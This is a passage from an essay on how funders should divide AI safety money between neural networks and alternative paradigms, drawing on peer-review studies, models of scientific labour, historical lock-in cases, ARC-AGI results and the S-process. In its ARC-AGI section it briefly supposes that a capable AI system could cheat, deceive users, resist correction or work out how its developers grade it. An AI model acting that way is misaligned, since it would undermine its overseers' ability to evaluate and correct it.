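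A star's former collaborators may have been more active gatekeepers. Where they held a relatively small share of the subfield's NIH money, papers by non-collaborators increased by about 19 per cent, compared with 9 per cent where they held a larger share. This is the study's most direct evidence on concentrated funding, but the margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance. The gap was larger for seats on NIH panels, with non-collaborators' papers increasing by 14 per cent where few or none of the star's collaborators had served on a panel and not increasing where more had. But only about a tenth of the subfields in this comparison were in the group where more had served, and Azoulay and colleagues present all these breakdowns as correlations.

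It is also unclear how much science gained. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their work in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Subfields grew most where the star's own work had been losing momentum. A star who blocks new ideas at 61 may also have founded the subfield at 35. Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions.

The main limitation of Azoulay and colleagues' study for the argument about entrenchment is that it covers normal science. The outsiders brought fresh ideas into settled subfields but apparently did not overturn them. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier researchers had found little support for the claim that established scientists are slower than novices to accept paradigm-shifting ideas. The study therefore makes it more plausible that leading safety researchers deter people with other ideas about, say, interpretability,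 but it is much weaker evidence on whether those leaders could hold back a rival to neural networks.

### How reviewers score unusual proposals

Most people who propose an unusual project have to convince a reviewer before they can start. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 short proposals about diseases of the hormone system. The team recruited 142 accomplished researchers, some from the field and some from outside it, and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores. Reviewers did not know the names of the applicants or the other reviewers.

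Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a gap of about one point between the closest and most distant pairings. Since reviewers were assigned at random, closeness itself must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more of a proposal's flaws. They found no sign that reviewers were protecting their own careers, which they would have expected to produce especially harsh or generous scores for the very closest work.

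To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian label each proposal with standard medical keywords, then calculated the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. They ranked the proposals by that share. Moderately novel proposals did better than completely conventional ones, but the most novel fifth did markedly worse. A straight-line estimate puts the gap between the least and most novel proposals at 2.7 points, though it fits this pattern badly.

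The result about novelty is weaker than the one about expertise. Researchers can't randomly assign novelty to proposals, so Boudreau and colleagues had to adjust for things like a proposal's subject, its length and the applicant's record. They had that information only for applicants from the host university, who had submitted 72 proposals. That left 689 scores, and the most novel fifth amounted to perhaps 14 proposals. They also accept that very novel projects might be worse on average, in which case the low scores would be fair.

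If reviewers do undervalue novel work, adding more reviewers won't correct the bias. Setting aside differences between proposals and between generous and strict reviewers, individual scores varied with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Averaging 14 independent reviewers would reduce that noise to 1.7/√14, or about 0.45 points, but a penalty that all 14 apply would not shrink.

Discussion among reviewers could further disadvantage unfamiliar approaches. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 reviewers at seven universities evaluated 97 projects. After seeing other people's scores, reviewers were more likely to lower their own in response to criticism than to raise them in response to praise. Projects that divide opinion would therefore tend to end up with lower scores, and unfamiliar approaches probably divide opinion more than familiar ones.

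### Expertise and bias at the NIH

A funder could try to avoid bias by using reviewers with no stake in the outcome, but such reviewers often know less. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), a draft of a later article, sets out this trade-off in a simple model. In the model, a committee wants to fund good projects but relies on a reviewer to identify them. The reviewer understands projects in their own area better, but also benefits personally when the committee funds one.

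Suppose the committee could get a value of 10 by spending the money elsewhere, and an application is equally likely to be worth 4, 9 or 14. Without advice, the committee should reject every application, because the average is only 9. An expert can see each application's value but would also personally gain the equivalent of 2 from each grant, so the expert recommends anything worth more than 8. If the committee follows this advice, it gets 10, 9 or 14, an average of 11. An unbiased expert would raise the average to 11.3, so the biased advice still provides most of the benefit. But an expert who stood to gain 7 would recommend everything. The committee would learn nothing from that advice and would go back to rejecting every application.

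Li tested the trade-off using almost 100,000 NIH applications. She counted reviewers as related to an applicant if they had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Some NIH panel members serve for four years, while others come in as needed and have less influence. Li therefore compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of panel members but by different numbers of long-serving ones. In the draft, each additional long-serving member who had cited an applicant raised that applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, about the same effect as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. But related reviewers were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones. If the panels had treated related applicants like unrelated ones, the quality of the research they funded would have fallen by 2 to 3 per cent.

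The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding closely linked reviewers at around 3 per cent. It also reports Li's warning that a field that looks like a club may put off newcomers, who don't appear in the data because they never apply.

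Li measured quality by citations to related papers that applicants published soon after the review. She could do this even for rejected applications, because the grants required so much preliminary evidence that many applicants had nearly finished the work before they applied. This measure is sensible for an established line of research but poor for a new paradigm, which has few finished results and few people to cite them. The data can therefore show that insiders are good at choosing among familiar projects, but not that they would recognise a good unfamiliar one.

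Li found that NIH reviewers favoured applicants whose work was related to their own, whereas Boudreau found that reviewers at a medical school were tougher on proposals close to their own work. The difference may arise because NIH panels know who the applicants are and discuss applications together, while the medical school's reviewers worked alone on anonymous proposals. People may be critical of ideas they understand well but generous to colleagues whose work they respect. If so, a funder whose staff know most applicants should expect a result closer to Li's.

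Reviewers also have limited ability to rank good proposals. Lab Manager's *Researchers peer review system for awarding NIH grants is flawed* describes how Arturo Casadevall and colleagues reanalysed NIH grants. Review scores separated very good projects from very bad ones, but within the top 20 per cent they barely predicted which projects would be cited most. If that holds elsewhere, a funder with many good applications could choose among the best for variety and lose little quality. The funder would still have to recognise which unfamiliar proposals belong near the top.

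### Dividing researchers between two approaches

These studies show how individual proposals fare, but not how many approaches a field should pursue. The philosopher Philip Kitcher treated that as a problem of dividing labour. A field can be better off if some researchers work on an approach that everyone in it considers less promising, because another team adds more to an untried approach than to a crowded one.

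Suppose that ten scientists want to solve a problem and have two approaches. If *k* of them work on approach A, it succeeds with probability

0.8 × *k*/(*k* + 1).

Approach B follows the same formula with 0.4 in place of 0.8, so it is always half as promising as A for a team of the same size. With all ten scientists on A, the community has a 73 per cent chance of success. If three move to B, A's chance falls only slightly, to 70 per cent, and B has a 30 per cent chance. As long as the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

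1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79.

No other split does better. Yet if each scientist just asked which approach was more likely to work, all ten would choose A.

Kitcher pointed out that less noble motives can improve the outcome. Suppose that each successful approach earns a prize of 1, shared equally among those who worked on it. If all ten scientists work on A, each can expect 0.073. A lone scientist on B would have a 20 per cent chance of success and could expect 0.2, so someone will switch. The scientists stop moving when seven are on A and three are on B, because each can then expect 0.1 and anyone who moved would get less. In this example, competition for credit produces the best division of labour.

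A funder can easily undo this. If it pays everyone on A an extra 0.13, all ten will work on A, and the community's chance of success will drop from 79 to 73 per cent. This can happen even when the funder is right about which approach is better, if it pays people for working on that approach without considering how many are already doing so.

This conclusion depends on the example's numbers. If B had almost no chance of success, everyone should work on A, and if each approach needed eight people to make progress, splitting the group would make both fail. The second exception matters in AI because researchers may learn little from a small experiment about how an approach would perform at scale.

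### When everyone sees the same results

Kitcher's scientists know how promising each approach is, but real ones have to find out. Another philosopher, Kevin Zollman, modelled communities that learn as they go. In outline, the model repeats four steps:

1. Each scientist uses whichever of two methods they currently think is better.
2. They see how often it succeeds.
3. They share the results with the colleagues they are connected to.
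4. Everyone updates their opinion of the methods from the results they have seen, and chooses again.

Scientists collect evidence only about the methods they use, so if bad luck leads all of them to abandon the better method, no new results will correct the mistake. Zollman found that a community in which people share results with fewer colleagues can be more likely to settle on the better method, though it takes longer.

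A simplified example shows why. Scientists know that an old method works half the time, but they don't yet know that a new one works 60 per cent of the time. Five of them each try the new method three times, and they give it up if it succeeds in fewer than half of the trials they know about. If they pool their 15 results, there is a 21 per cent chance that seven or fewer are successes, in which case all five give up. If they keep their results to themselves, each is more likely to give up (35 per cent), but the chance that all five do is only 0.35⁵, or about half of 1 per cent. At least one will therefore almost certainly keep using the new method, and can persuade the others later.

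The philosophers Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later found that this advantage holds only in a limited range of cases, mainly where learning is hard.

In the same example, if the new method worked 90 per cent of the time, the chance that 15 pooled results would mislead everyone would be about 3 in 100,000, and the scientists would lose nothing by sharing. The danger also shrinks quickly as they run more trials.

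Choosing between paradigms in AI is probably hard in the relevant sense, because a fair trial of an alternative is expensive and researchers can run very few. But methods in the model never improve, whereas an approach to AI usually gets better as people work on it. Abandoning an approach early is therefore even riskier than the model implies, because early results understate its potential.

### One source of advice

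A single influential adviser could have a similar effect to sharing every result. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated communities of 100 research teams to see what happens when many of them consult the same AI tool. Their study was about AI tools, but the same advice could come from a funder that tells everyone to copy the current leader.

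Each team makes 20 yes-or-no choices about how to do its research, and the value of a choice depends on some of the others. Suppose a neural network with empirical tests is worth 7, a logic-based system with formal proofs is worth 10, and either mixture is worth 4. A team that starts with the neural network and changes one thing at a time will drop to 4 whichever change it tries, so it will stay at 7 and never discover the combination worth 10.

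In each round, a team may copy a more successful neighbour, try a change within its own expertise, or consult the tool, which shows ten of the 20 choices made by the best team in the whole community. Fazelpour and colleagues measured diversity by counting the choices on which pairs of teams differed and adding up these counts over the rounds until the community converged. Access to the tool reduced diversity by 25 per cent on average.

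That loss was not always harmful. When the ten choices the tool covered had little to do with the other ten, teams that made moderate use of it often produced better research than teams without it. When the two halves were closely connected, the advice helped little and heavy use did harm, because what worked for the leader did not suit everyone else. Teams using the tool also tended to improve quickly at first and then agree too soon. Those with narrow expertise could still come out ahead, but those with broad expertise often ended up doing worse than they would have without the tool.

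The choice of technique in AI seems closely tied to choices of hardware, safety tests and staff. Giving every team the same advice is therefore more likely to do harm in AI than in a field whose problems can be solved separately. The simulation may also understate a funder's influence, because simulated teams ignore advice that doesn't improve their work, while a researcher who needs a salary may have to follow it. However, a good funder does more than steer teams toward the current leader, and can deliberately pay different teams to do different things.

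### From medicine to AI safety

The NIH is also a dominant funder, but it relies on many reviewers. According to Li, it has about 180 standing panels with 15 to 30 long-serving members each, or 2,700 to 5,400 people in total. Coefficient Giving expects to provide more than half of the money on Manifund's list of safety funders, and it relies on a far smaller staff. A blind spot shared by a few grantmakers can therefore affect much more of the field than the same blind spot on one NIH panel, which makes how reviewers treat novelty a greater concern.

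It also makes Li's model more relevant. Open Philanthropy admitted that its staff might be unable to tell useful proposals from off-target ones in some less conventional areas. In the model, even an unprejudiced committee that can't tell applications apart rejects all of them, including those worth 14, if the average application is worth less than the alternative use of the money.

Having more funders helps only if they judge independently. If each of four funders has a 20 per cent chance of accepting a good but unusual proposal, the chance that at least one does is

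1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59.

If all four funders follow the same adviser, the chance stays at 20 per cent. Independent decisions also make bad proposals more likely to be funded. One with a 5 per cent chance at each funder would have a 19 per cent chance of being accepted by at least one of the four. But safety funders share some donors and probably some advisers, so an applicant has fewer separate chances than the number of funders suggests.

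The inference from the deaths of star scientists is weaker for AI safety because the field is young. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that gatekeeping may be useful when a field is starting out, because shared assumptions and methods let people build on each other's work. AI safety has been a largely experimental field for only about a decade. However, it took most of its experimental methods from machine learning, which already had many shared assumptions, so it may need less gatekeeping than a field that has to develop its own.

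Philanthropy could also weaken the inference from medical grant panels. A private donor doesn't need a panel's agreement or a nearly finished result, and can back one person's unusual idea on a hunch. Open Philanthropy's planning grants for moonshots were a modest example. But this freedom matters little if donors rarely use it, and the high bar Open Philanthropy set for such work suggests that it used the freedom sparingly.

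The AI industry's wealth helps some researchers more than others when funders reject their proposals. Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier findings that scientists abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals, along with the related lines of research. A safety researcher whose interpretability project is rejected may be able to continue it at an AI company. Someone who wanted to study probabilistic programs has fewer alternatives, so a rejection is more likely to end the work. Donors' decisions therefore matter more to alternative paradigms than donors' share of total AI spending would suggest.

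Industry also controls the most capable models. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to have an advantage where research needs scarce and expensive equipment, and less friction in fields where people work alone or in small groups. Newcomers should therefore find it harder to break into research on frontier models than into agent foundations, which needs little equipment. But an alternative paradigm also needs expensive computing once it moves beyond theory, and its supporters then depend on whoever will pay for it.

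Finally, opening AI safety to outsiders would not necessarily bring in other paradigms. In the life sciences, newcomers came from many neighbouring subfields and brought their own ideas. AI safety's largest neighbour by far is mainstream machine learning, where most people work on neural networks. Weaker gatekeeping might therefore bring the field better ideas about neural networks without making it much more likely to study anything else.

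## What is lost when alternatives are dropped, and what focus gains

Funding a second approach usually means giving less to the first, so the decision is partly a matter of arithmetic. The following example is only illustrative, since nobody knows the real numbers. A donor has 100 units of money to divide between approach A, which tries to make one kind of AI safe, and approach B, which tries to do the same for another kind. If the donor spends *x* on A, it succeeds with probability

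0.6(1 − e^(−*x*/40)),

and if the donor spends *y* on B, it succeeds with probability

0.3(1 − e^(−*y*/15)).

A is more promising, but both have diminishing returns. With the whole budget, A has a 55 per cent chance of success. Taking away the last 20 units lowers this only to 52 per cent, and the same 20 units give B a 22 per cent chance. If one success is enough, and the approaches succeed or fail independently, the 80/20 split works with probability

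1 − 0.48 × 0.78 ≈ 0.63.

The exact division hardly matters. Anything between 60 and 90 units for A gives a 60 to 63 per cent chance.

Now suppose safety work helps only with the kind of system that companies build, and let *q* be the chance that they build B's kind. Spending everything on A then succeeds with probability 0.551(1 − *q*), while the 80/20 split succeeds with probability 0.519(1 − *q*) + 0.221*q*. The split is better only if *q* is more than about 13 per cent.

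| Situation | All 100 on A | 80 on A, 20 on B | 60 on A, 40 on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success is enough | 55% | 63% | 62% |
| Success must match the system built, with a 5% chance of B | 52% | 50% | 46% |
| Success must match the system built, with a 25% chance of B | 41% | 44% | 42% |
| One success is enough, but B's first 20 units produce nothing | 55% | 52% | 58% |

People who disagree about diversity in AI safety are often solving different problems. Someone who hopes to discover a safer kind of AI tends to assume that developers would switch to it, so one success would be enough. Someone who develops safety methods for a company's next model assumes that the company has already decided what to build. Each may be right about their own problem. A third problem would arise if companies built both kinds of system, because both would have to be safe, and the 80/20 split would then succeed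 only 11 per cent of the time.

If safety results transfer between kinds of AI, the case for focus and the case for keeping alternatives move closer together. Even if nobody ever builds B's kind of system, splitting the work between A and B is better than pursuing A alone as long as a success on B has more than a 30 per cent chance of also making A's kind safe.

The example also shows how someone could expect a new paradigm fairly soon and still decline to fund one. Scott Alexander's rule of thumb gave a 25 per cent chance of an advance as big as deep learning within about five years. If five alternatives are equally likely to be that advance, each has only a 5 per cent chance, and a donor who could back only one of them would do better to spend everything on A, even though the 25 per cent figure seems to favour the split.

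The answer changes again if B has a minimum viable budget because, suppose, its first 20 units go on hiring and building tools and produce no results. If one success is enough, the 80/20 split is now worse than ignoring B, while a 60/40 split is better than both. Once B's set-up costs exceed about 31 units, no split beats spending everything on A. A donor who gives each alternative a token grant may therefore do worse than one who ignores the alternatives or one who funds them substantially.

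### Neural networks in the lean years

Neural networks were once the neglected alternative. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed an early neural network called the perceptron. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. It can't detect when exactly one of two switches is on. The threshold can't be negative, or the device would output yes with both switches off. Each switch's weight would have to exceed the threshold by itself, but then the two together would exceed it too. A network with an extra layer can do the job, but in the 1960s nobody had a good way to train one.

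In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved several limits on neural networks in their book *Perceptrons*, and many people concluded that such networks were a dead end. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed people on both sides and argued that the proofs did not justify that conclusion. The proofs applied to single-layer networks, and Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" about networks with more layers. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that the potential of perceptrons was still mostly unexplored, but by then few people were paying attention.

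Most of the money had gone elsewhere before the book came out. Rosenblatt's main backer, the US Office of Naval Research, had about $40,000 or $50,000 to offer. The Pentagon's research agency ARPA had hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it had chosen symbolic AI, and the centres it funded also controlled most of the access to computers. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two leaders of symbolic AI, cited the absence of specific competing theories as evidence for their own, though funders had helped to bring about that absence. Arguments for neural networks based on the lack of a mature rival today may have the same weakness.

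Even so, the lean years may have done less harm than it seems. Yovits, who had worked with Rosenblatt at the naval office, told Olazaran that a large perceptron would have been pointless with the hardware of the time. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy* makes a similar point about later computers. Ordinary computers saved expensive silicon by reusing one small processor, whereas special hardware for neural networks would have needed so much silicon that it would probably have been unaffordable.

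More funding in 1970 would therefore have produced few impressive machines, but it might have led to new ideas. Discovering how to train a multilayer network takes much less hardware than making the network useful, and the standard method, backpropagation, became widely known only in the 1980s. If the lack of funding delayed anything important, it was probably theory of this kind.

Neural network research survived partly by moving into other fields. In the 1970s Teuvo Kohonen, Geoffrey Hinton, Stephen Grossberg and a few others kept working on neural networks, often to answer questions about brains or memory rather than to build intelligent machines. Europe had relatively more of this work than the United States. An approach that loses its place in AI can survive if researchers in another discipline have their own reasons to pursue it. Surviving this way is easier for brain-inspired AI than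 for an approach with no use outside AI.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a small funder that became important later, made Hinton a fellow in 1987, soon after he moved to Toronto (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). Neural networks revived in the late 1980s but went out of fashion again. Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Deep Dojo's *Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, recalls having to twist students' arms to get them to work on neural networks around 2000, because they feared that reviewers would reject their papers, as reviewers quite often did.

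In 2004 Hinton started a CIFAR programme on neural computation, with Bengio and Yann LeCun among its members, and the following year it held a summer school for 28 people. *Meet the Man Google Hired to Make AI a Reality* (2014) describes the programme as an invitation-only group of computer scientists, neuroscientists, physicists and others with "a small amount of funding". Eight years after it began, Hinton and two students built AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition. Farrow (2019) reports in *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'* that Hinton has called the programme "crucial". CIFAR published that article and has an interest in repeating the praise, but the members' later careers make it believable.

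CIFAR helped to keep a group of neural network specialists together until graphics chips, which the games industry had paid for, made testing neural networks at scale cheap enough for a university laboratory. CIFAR did not fund such a test itself. An approach's minimum viable budget can therefore fall over time, and supporting its researchers in the meantime may cost far less than proving that it works.

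But people remember CIFAR because its bet succeeded. Marvin Denicoff, who funded AI research at the naval office after Yovits left, complained that researchers often told him one more year or one more million dollars would have been enough. Some approaches are unpopular for good reason. To estimate how often patient funding succeeds, we would need a list of the approaches that small funders supported for decades without result, as well as the successes.

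An approach can also be useful without replacing the dominant one. Klinger and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which beat a Go champion in 2016 by combining neural networks with tree search, a much older technique. The proof checkers that now verify AI-written mathematics come from the logical tradition. If everyone had dropped that tradition when neural networks became dominant, some of the current paradigm's most impressive results would be much harder to trust.

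### The light-water reactor

Some dropped alternatives don't come back as neural networks did. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away heat and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use gas or heavy water. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light water came to dominate although people considered it inferior to other technologies, largely because the US Navy had adopted it early and developed it for submarines. By the time a civilian market appeared, light water had a long head start.

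According to NEI Magazine's *Pressuring light water*, in the first years of civilian nuclear power gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, and the reasons for choosing light water reactors instead were largely unrelated to the technology itself.

The navy wanted to move submarines, not to produce cheap and safe electricity, and an early customer can shape a technology for everyone who comes later. Deep learning similarly suits advertising and media companies, which have enormous amounts of data. Klinger and colleagues point out that education has less data and that opaque systems are less suitable for high-stakes medical decisions. If researchers drop the alternatives, users in education and medicine may have to make do with a technique developed around other users' needs.

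However, a country choosing a reactor today may be right to choose light water even if the original choice was a mistake. Engineers have run these reactors for decades and know a great deal about how they fail. That experience is an advantage, even though it comes partly from light water's early lead. The same argument applies to staying with a familiar kind of AI.

### Doubts about lock-in stories

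Liebowitz and Margolis think many famous stories of lock-in are wrong, including one about video recorders. Sony launched the Betamax in 1975 with tapes that lasted an hour, and for almost two years it had the American market virtually to itself. In 1977 the electronics company RCA began selling a machine in the rival VHS format that could record for four hours. VHS was outselling Beta within months, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it.

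Liebowitz and Margolis cite four *Consumer Reports* reviews, of which two found that VHS had the better picture, one preferred Beta and one found no difference. These reviews count against the common claim that the worse format won. VHS overcame Beta's two-year lead because it offered longer recording time, which buyers cared about. Deep learning overcame a much longer lead once it had a similarly clear advantage on image recognition, so researchers can evidently abandon a dominant approach when a rival is much better at something they want.

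Arthur's example shows how the subsidy that Liebowitz and Margolis have in mind could rescue a neglected technique. Technique B is worth 4 to each of its first ten adopters and 7 to each of the next ten, while A starts at 10. B's owner could pay the first ten adopters 6 each and the next ten 3 each, or 90 in total. After that, B would be at least as attractive as A to every newcomer. Over a hundred adopters, B is worth 1,750 and A only 1,450, so the owner could recover the subsidy from later users. (Liebowitz and Margolis give B's total as 2,090, apparently because they counted 110 adopters.)

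This solution works less well for AI research. A company can own a video format, but nobody owns symbolic AI or probabilistic programming, so a company that paid to develop either would share much of the benefit with its rivals. Klinger and colleagues discuss an economic model by Daron Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to improve the dominant technology, even though society would be better off if some of them preserved an alternative. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) also limit their verdict to private markets, which excludes philanthropic grants for AI safety, and they add that less is known about other settings.

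Liebowitz and Margolis's objection to "what if" claims is harder to answer. Some people said that if manufacturers had spent the twentieth century improving electric cars, those cars might have been better than petrol ones. Liebowitz and Margolis replied in 1995 that nobody can refute such a claim, because it depends on what people would have learned from research they never did. The same is true of the claims that symbolic AI would have flourished with a hundred billion dollars and that it would have failed anyway. Cowan's account of nuclear reactors has this weakness too, since the rival designs never had as much development as light-water reactors.

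Electric cars have since become serious competitors, helped by batteries developed for cameras, phones and laptops. They may not have been the better choice in 1900, but their history shows that an alternative can lose for most of a century because it lacks one component. That component may come from people working on something else, as graphics chips did for neural networks. It is therefore risky to judge an alternative by its current performance, but it is also risky to fund it indefinitely in the hope that the missing component will appear.

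### What focus buys

Focus saves money on shared tools. Suppose a field has $20 million, the software and training materials for each kind of AI cost $5 million, and each research project then costs $500,000. Researchers who all study one kind of AI can afford 30 projects. If they split between two kinds, they have to buy two sets of tools and can afford only 20. The example probably understates the advantage of neural networks, because companies such as Google and Meta have already paid for much of the software and give it away.

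Results also accumulate faster when people study similar systems. A researcher who finds a way to detect deception in one language model can ask colleagues to try it on several others the same week. They can run the original code, and if the method fails, they will probably know why. Someone with a new kind of logical planner may have no colleagues who could repeat their experiments. Researchers who work this closely can also share a mistake, as in Zollman's model, but researchers who can't check one another's work may never notice their mistakes.

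A deadline makes focus more valuable. Suppose the money in the opening example arrives at 10 units a year, and dangerous AI arrives after three years instead of ten. The donor can then spend only 30 units. If safety work must match the system that companies build, an 80/20 split is now worthwhile only if the chance that they build B's kind exceeds 32 per cent, compared with 13 per cent before. The threshold rises because extra money for A still does a lot of good when A has had so little. A minimum budget of 20 units for B would weaken the case for splitting further, since B would get only 6 units over the three years.

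People who agree about every approach's prospects can therefore still disagree about funding because they expect different deadlines. A reasonable compromise for someone unsure of the deadline is to spend heavily on neural networks now and keep the cheapest alternatives going, since those may still matter if the deadline is later.

### What the ARC-AGI results show

The case for alternatives also depends on how far the current paradigm can go. François Chollet, an AI researcher who has long doubted that bigger networks alone would lead to general intelligence, created the ARC-AGI tests to expose what existing systems lacked. In the earlier versions, a system is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising a lot of text should help little.

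In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on the second version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The third version puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. Eight months later, Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so part of the remaining gap seems to come from the software around the model.

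These results weaken the case for funding alternatives on the grounds that neural networks have reached their limits. Chollet's tests identified real weaknesses, and researchers largely overcame them without leaving the paradigm. A critic can always propose a harder test, and some future test may reveal a weakness that scaling and better training can't fix. But after two such rapid improvements, the critic should explain why the next weakness couldn't be overcome in the same way.

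The results provide very little evidence about safety. An ARC-AGI score measures how many problems a system can solve, not whether it would cheat, deceive its users or resist correction. Some of the same skills could even make a system harder to supervise, because one that can work out how to score points in an unfamiliar game may also be good at working out how its developers grade it.

In terms of the opening example, progress on ARC-AGI makes it more likely that companies will keep building A's kind of system and that dangerous AI will arrive soon, which are both reasons to spend more on A. But it is not evidence about the chance, put at 0.6 in the example, that A could be made safe with unlimited spending. A pessimist about neural networks might put that chance at 0.2. An 80/20 split of the full 100 units would then be worthwhile even if the chance that companies build B's kind of system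 were only 5 per cent. Two people could therefore accept the same ARC-AGI scores, agree on what companies will probably build, and still reasonably disagree about whether to fund an alternative.

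## Ways of funding more than one approach

A donor who wants to hedge has to find people working on other approaches, judge work that the donor's usual advisers may not understand, and keep paying for it while it is unfashionable. Funders have tried several methods that could help, mostly outside AI. They have usually measured how these methods change grant applications and funding decisions, and rarely how they change the resulting science.

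### The S-process

A committee that averages its members' scores will tend to reject a proposal that one member loves and the others don't understand. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, for Dustin Moskovitz, tries to avoid this with a procedure called the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"). According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* and Manifund's bulletin, a round works roughly like this:

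1. About 40 people, each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, read early applications and can make quick grants. An applicant who receives one is guaranteed a place in the main round.
2. About a dozen evaluators draw a curve for each application they assess. The curve shows how much good they think another dollar would do when the applicant already has, say, $100,000 or $500,000.
3. The evaluators discuss the applications and adjust their curves.
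4. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, to show how much money each of them should direct.
5. Software simulates the result. The evaluators take turns giving to whichever applicant they value most at that point.
6. The funder makes final adjustments.

Suppose three evaluators direct $300,000 each. All three think a project to test language models would do 6 units of good per dollar, up to $1 million. One thinks a project on probabilistic programs would do 9 units per dollar for its first $200,000, and the other two think it would do no good. The project on probabilistic programs averages 3 units per dollar, so a committee that used average ratings would spend the whole $900,000 on testing. Under the S-process, the evaluator who favors probabilistic programs gives them $200,000 and gives the remaining $100,000 to testing.

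The fund says it prefers projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. It also uses a simulated extra evaluator that averages the others' curves, but this accounted for only about a tenth of the money in 2025. In that round, the fund recommended $1.6 million for MIRI, 97 per cent of which came from one group of three evaluators. Most of the sum was a matching pledge, which MIRI could collect only by raising money elsewhere.

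The drawback is that the evaluator who rates a project highest often overrates it. In the medical school experiment described earlier, individual scores varied by about 1.7 points. If 12 evaluators make independent errors of that size, the highest of their scores will be about 2.8 points too high on average. The fund lets evaluators publicly disown a recommendation, but in 2025 they did so for only two organisations.

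The S-process has supported some work that doesn't depend on neural networks. The 2025 list includes $977,000, a little under 3 per cent of the $34.33 million total, for the Agent Foundations Field Network, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory and a research programme led by the mathematician Sam Eisenstat. Adding the independent theorists John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor brings the share to about 5 per cent. All of this work is theoretical, and most of the remaining money went to policy, biosecurity, training and research on existing models. A procedure that protects minority opinions can evidently still give little money to other ways of building AI if few evaluators or applicants favour them.

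### The 2026 round

In 2026 the fund recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, about twice what it had expected. Manifund reports how the money was divided among three groups of evaluators, which the fund calls tracks, and the simulated average.

| Track | Evaluators | Expected ($ million) | Recommended ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | 10–20 | 13.49 |
| Freedom | 3 | 2–4 | 31.22 |
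| Fairness | 3 | 2–4 | 8.02 |
| Simulated average | none | not listed | 10.40 |

Three people therefore steered about half of the money. The S-process allows this when funders find those people convincing, but the variety of grants then depends heavily on who the evaluators are.

The round also had problems. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the organisation behind the process, admitted that it had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". Some applications that evaluators had recommended did not go ahead. The fund now asks a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on contested grants. The panel's advice isn't binding, and the fund says it was wrong to suggest earlier that the panel could veto grants. Even so, asking established organisations about the most disputed proposals brings back some of the consensus that the S-process was designed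 to avoid.

One of the 2026 evaluators complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the work took far longer than the promised 30 hours, the software was full of bugs, and applicants waited five months for a decision. The evaluator probably read no application in full, and others often relied on AI summaries. Some evaluators also drew curves that did not match their views. One first indicated that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, then changed this after a colleague objected. The fund's operator replied that evaluators only had to skim the roughly 200 proposals and form opinions on 50, and that quick grants had already paid out over $8 million that spring.

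Hurried reading probably hurts unfamiliar approaches most. An evaluator who has followed interpretability for years can judge another interpretability project from a summary, but a new kind of logical planner takes longer to understand. An evaluator who believes nobody can use more than $1.7 million will also never give an alternative enough to build anything large.

Another criticism is that temporary evaluators can only choose among the proposals they receive. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* compares the S-process with a permanent foundation, whose staff can follow a grantee for years, attach conditions and make long-term promises. A commenter adds that a foundation can decide that a project should exist and then look for people to do it. Another commenter cites the Rockefeller Foundation, which helped create molecular biology by recruiting people and building institutions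 as well as paying for research. This active grantmaking seems particularly important for alternatives to neural networks. Max Harms's corrigibility fund, for example, received fewer mathematical and philosophical proposals than hoped.

The fund's operator answered that three to six evaluators usually return each year and that the permanent staff remember past rounds. Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the S-process, thinks that foundation staff tend to protect one another's reputations in front of the donor, while rival evaluators criticise each other. Rival evaluators may therefore be better at noticing a field that everyone has neglected, though permanent staff may be better at building it up.

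### Lightcone Commons

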